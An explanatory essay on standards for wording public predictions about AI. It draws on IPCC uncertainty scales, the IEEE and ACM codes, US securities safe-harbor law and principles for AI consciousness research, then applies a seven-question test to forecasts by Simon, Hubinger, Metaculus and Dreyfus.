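The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) provides one scale for how probable an outcome is and another for how far to trust a finding.

The likelihood scale gives ordinary words fixed meanings.

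| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level based on how much good evidence there is, how consistent it is, and how far experts agree. They must also provide a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind the finding.

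Authors who don't know how likely an outcome is should say so rather than call it "about as likely as not." The reasons a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads are well understood, but someone who says "fifty-fifty" about machines governing a country well by 2040 may mean only that she has no idea.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also describe several levels of precision, and authors should be only as precise as their evidence allows. If a quantity is ambiguous or scientists poorly understand what determines it, authors should describe the evidence and the disagreement, explain what the outcome depends on, and assign no level of confidence. With better evidence, they may give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range. They may give a probability for an event, which is one of the more precise kinds of statement, only if their confidence is high or very high.

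A forecast of next year's score on an established AI benchmark belongs near the top of this ladder. "AGI by 2030" belongs at the bottom until the speaker defines AGI. A forecast of extinction also belongs at the bottom, because the AI experts in the 2022 tournament could not agree on the order of magnitude of its probability, so an estimate of 10% is too precise by the panel's standard.

Under the same guidance, however, authors should describe improbable outcomes with very large or irreversible effects, in numbers if possible and in words if not. They may also judge a cause and its effect separately. A speaker could therefore say that nobody knows whether superintelligence will arrive this decade, but that the danger would be grave if it did and nobody knew how to control it. She would then need to defend only the claim about danger with confidence.

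If experts under this system describe both extinction by AI and an alien landing as cases of "limited evidence", a legislator can't tell which deserves more of her attention. A rough personal estimate helps her rank them, even if it fails the panel's standard. The better compromise is to allow the estimate but require the speaker to add, in the same sentence, that it is a judgement and that other informed people give very different figures.

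Even trained authors have trouble using two scales. Future Earth complained that part of the summary of the IPCC's fifth report gave policymakers no numbers for its terms, and that adding "high confidence" to a general statement seemed to mean little more than "we think that". *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, describes criticism that authors had applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between them remained unclear. Review editors check the wording of the panel's reports, but scientists can ignore the scales in interviews.

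### What computing's professional codes require

Many AI researchers belong to societies that already have professional codes. Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) promise in its code "to be honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data". They also promise to acknowledge and correct errors, disclose unavoidable conflicts of interest, and promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

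The word "realistic" matters because even a sincere prediction can be unrealistic. Simon believed his ten-year deadlines, but his evidence did not support them. The Association for Computing Machinery's code (ACM, 2018) prohibits "deliberately false or misleading claims", but a breach would be hard to prove against an enthusiast. Under the code, members should also give the public objective and credible evaluations of computer systems, which a careless enthusiast could fail to do.

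ACM tells members to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm" and to consider blowing the whistle if their leaders do nothing. Because "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", it also tells members to assess the situation carefully before reporting. Both societies recognise a duty to warn about signs of danger that a member has come across, but neither asks anyone to estimate the chance of extinction.

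Enforcement is limited. Under ACM's procedures as of 2022, a person could file a complaint against a member, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. Because of the 180-day limit, a complaint about a ten-year prediction has to concern its grounds or wording, since its outcome is still unknown, and these are the right basis for judging whether the prediction was responsible.

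The proceedings are confidential, though, so they create no public record of what counts as an unrealistic forecast. IEEE strengthened its process in 2021 by adding a central place to report misconduct and new rules for judging and punishing it, according to The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021). But people can run an AI company without joining either society, and the threat of expulsion would do little to constrain a chief executive who isn't a member.

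### What the law requires of companies

US law gives companies a stronger reason to qualify their predictions. Since 1995, a safe harbor in the U.S. Code has protected companies from private lawsuits over certain forward-looking statements that turn out to be wrong. It covers revenue projections, product plans and the assumptions behind them. A company can get this protection by identifying a statement as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors that could cause actual results to differ materially".

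If a company announced that its agents would do most office work by 2028, it would have to name the things most likely to prevent this, such as unreliable agents or a shortage of chips, and not just say that the future is uncertain. Investors could then judge those obstacles for themselves.

The law is much less demanding than that example suggests, because a company can also escape liability without giving any warning. The person suing must prove that whoever made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading, so an executive who sincerely believes a wild forecast is protected. This rule in the U.S. Code also imposes no duty to update a forecast, even one the company no longer believes.

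The protection applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells its shares to the public. There is a good case for that exclusion, because investors know least about a company then and its owners have the most to gain from a grand prediction. Such predictions are still legal, but the company has to defend them under the ordinary rules on fraud.

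The SEC can change these exclusions by rule, and it is now reconsidering related restrictions. In May 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would welcome changes to the "gun-jumping" rules, which limit what a company may say while it is going public (Insurance Journal, *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs*, 2026). The law firm A&O Shearman expects final versions of some of the agency's wider reforms in early 2027 (*The SEC’s Public Company Agenda*, 2026). If companies get more freedom to talk to investors before a sale, what they say will depend more on their own restraint.

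Congress wrote the safe harbor for investors. It does not help a student choosing a career or a voter worried about extinction, though either may rely just as heavily on an executive's forecast.

### A rule for research on machine consciousness

Experts on machine consciousness dispute even the field's basic premises. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) propose five principles for organisations that study AI consciousness or build advanced AI. The last, on communication, is that they should avoid "overconfident or misleading statements regarding their ability to understand and create conscious AI" and acknowledge the uncertainties in their work.

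Butlin and Lappas object to overconfidence in denials as well as promises. A company might train its chatbot to insist that it could not be conscious, to avoid awkward attention. Butlin and Lappas consider this misleading, since many experts think that AI consciousness is possible. They would prefer the chatbot to express uncertainty or direct users to a page about the evidence. A company may still explain why it thinks its present systems are not conscious, provided it does so without overstating its confidence.

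Promises need the same care. A laboratory may say that it is building systems based on a particular theory of consciousness, but it should not present the theory as a known solution. The paper also favors the slogan "Safe AI through understanding consciousness" over "Our mission is to solve consciousness", because the second makes a conscious machine sound like a prize and could start a race to build one.

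An earlier paper that Butlin co-wrote shows how to state the premise a forecast depends on. It concluded that people could realistically build conscious AI in the near term if computational functionalism is true. On that view, running the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. A reader who rejects the view can see that the forecast gives her little reason to change her mind. The philosopher David Chalmers went further and suggested a chance of 25% or more that successors to today's language models would be conscious within a decade, though he warned readers not to take the exact figures too seriously.

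Nobody enforces these principles. Butlin and Lappas suggest that organisations commit to them publicly, submit to outside audits and appoint directors to monitor compliance. They admit that this may fail when incentives to misbehave are strong, and expect that laws will probably be necessary. As their profession's rules require, they disclose that Conscium, a company working on machine consciousness, funded Butlin's work and that Lappas is affiliated with it.

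### Seven questions for a public prediction

These standards come from different fields, but together they suggest a short test. A listener can put these questions to anyone who makes a public prediction about AI:

1. Is the speaker reporting something she has observed, predicting something, or offering a conjecture?
2. What does she mean by words such as "AGI", "understand" or "most office work"?
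3. What result, by what date, would show that she was right or wrong?
4. How likely does she think it is, and did she get that figure by counting, by calculation or by judgement?
5. Which disputed premises does the prediction depend on?
6. What does she stand to gain if people believe her?
7. Will she tell the same audience if she changes her mind or turns out to be wrong?

The last question asks for more than US securities law does, but no more than IEEE members have already promised.

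The table applies the test to Simon's chess prediction, Hubinger's estimate, a forecast from the prediction website Metaculus, and Dreyfus's claim about everyday language. When Narayanan and Kapoor discussed the Metaculus forecast, it gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040.

| | Simon, 1957: a computer will be chess champion within ten years | Hubinger, 2026: more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Metaculus: intelligence parity before 2040 | Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers cannot handle everyday language |
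|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Prediction, and he called it one | Prediction, given as his own opinion | Prediction | Impossibility, stated as a finding |
| Terms | Clear | Clear | "Parity" means results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science | Examples, but no standard of success |
| Resolution criteria | Clear | A deadline, but survival would not refute "more than 10%" | Clear | No date, though one good program would refute it |
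| Probability | None | A minimum only, from judgement | 96%, from over 1,300 people's judgements | None |
| Premises | Not stated | Partly stated: he feared self-improving AI, but did not say whether companies would keep racing | None attached to the figure | Argued at length |
| Interests | He described his own program to the audience | His job at Anthropic was public | Hard to know for a crowd | RAND, which hired him, published the report |
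| Correction | None: he still defended it in 1998 | Too early to say | Forecasters can revise their answers | None: he extended the argument in 1972 |

Listeners should not judge a prediction only by the number of good answers, because one bad answer can spoil it if it concerns the part the audience will remember. The Metaculus forecast does well on most questions, but a newspaper reader could easily misunderstand it because its title suggests much more than the exams measure. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think policymakers can learn very little from it.

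Simon's prediction would have been the easiest to repair. He could have said in one sentence, "I'd give it one chance in three that a computer will be chess champion within ten years, if programs like ours keep improving, and so far we have very few of them." The odds here are invented for illustration.

Dreyfus could have written that no existing program came close to handling everyday language and that he saw no reason to expect present methods to succeed.

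Hubinger's estimate is harder to fix because it lacks evidence, which better wording cannot supply. He could have written, for example, "Nobody can calculate this, and informed people disagree by a factor of a hundred. My guess is above 10% if companies keep racing." (The condition about racing is a guess at what he had in mind.) People who think such numbers are meaningless could still object to the 10%, but they could no longer accuse him of presenting a guess as a measurement.

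### Where the test would burden a warning

Careful wording takes time, and someone who has just seen a danger may have very little. The Thiokol engineers had one evening to argue against launching *Challenger*. If NASA had insisted on exact odds and resolution criteria before considering a delay, it would have helped the people who wanted to launch. In an emergency, the speaker should have to say only what she has seen, what she fears and what she wants people to do, and she can answer other questions later.

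The U.S. Code's safe harbor for forward-looking statements is a useful model for a speaker who has little time but is in no emergency. An executive speaking aloud does not have to list every risk. It is enough to say that the statement is forward-looking, that results might differ materially, and where listeners can find a written document that explains why. A researcher who posts a warning online could likewise link to a page explaining why the prediction might be wrong. Few readers would open it, though, so the post itself should include the most important condition, such as "if companies keep racing".

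Asking speakers to disclose their interests could expose people who need to stay anonymous. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 open letter did so anonymously, and fully disclosing their jobs and shareholdings might have identified them. A journalist or regulator who knows a speaker's identity could instead confirm that she works at the company and say whether she owns shares, which would give listeners most of the information they need.

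A false warning could also lead to a complaint under a professional code, and someone who fears that may keep quiet. ACM's word "misguided" is unhelpful because people could apply it to any warning that turned out to be wrong. ACM could reduce the fear by stating that it judges a warning by the evidence the member had at the time.

The most serious problem is that the test applies only to people who speak. An executive who never mentions a danger doesn't have to define anything or give any odds, while an employee who warns about it has to answer seven questions. Listeners can partly correct this imbalance by asking the same questions of anyone who offers reassurance, such as Jensen Huang, who dismissed the risk of extinction. He had more time and staff to help him choose his words than an engineer has the night before a launch.
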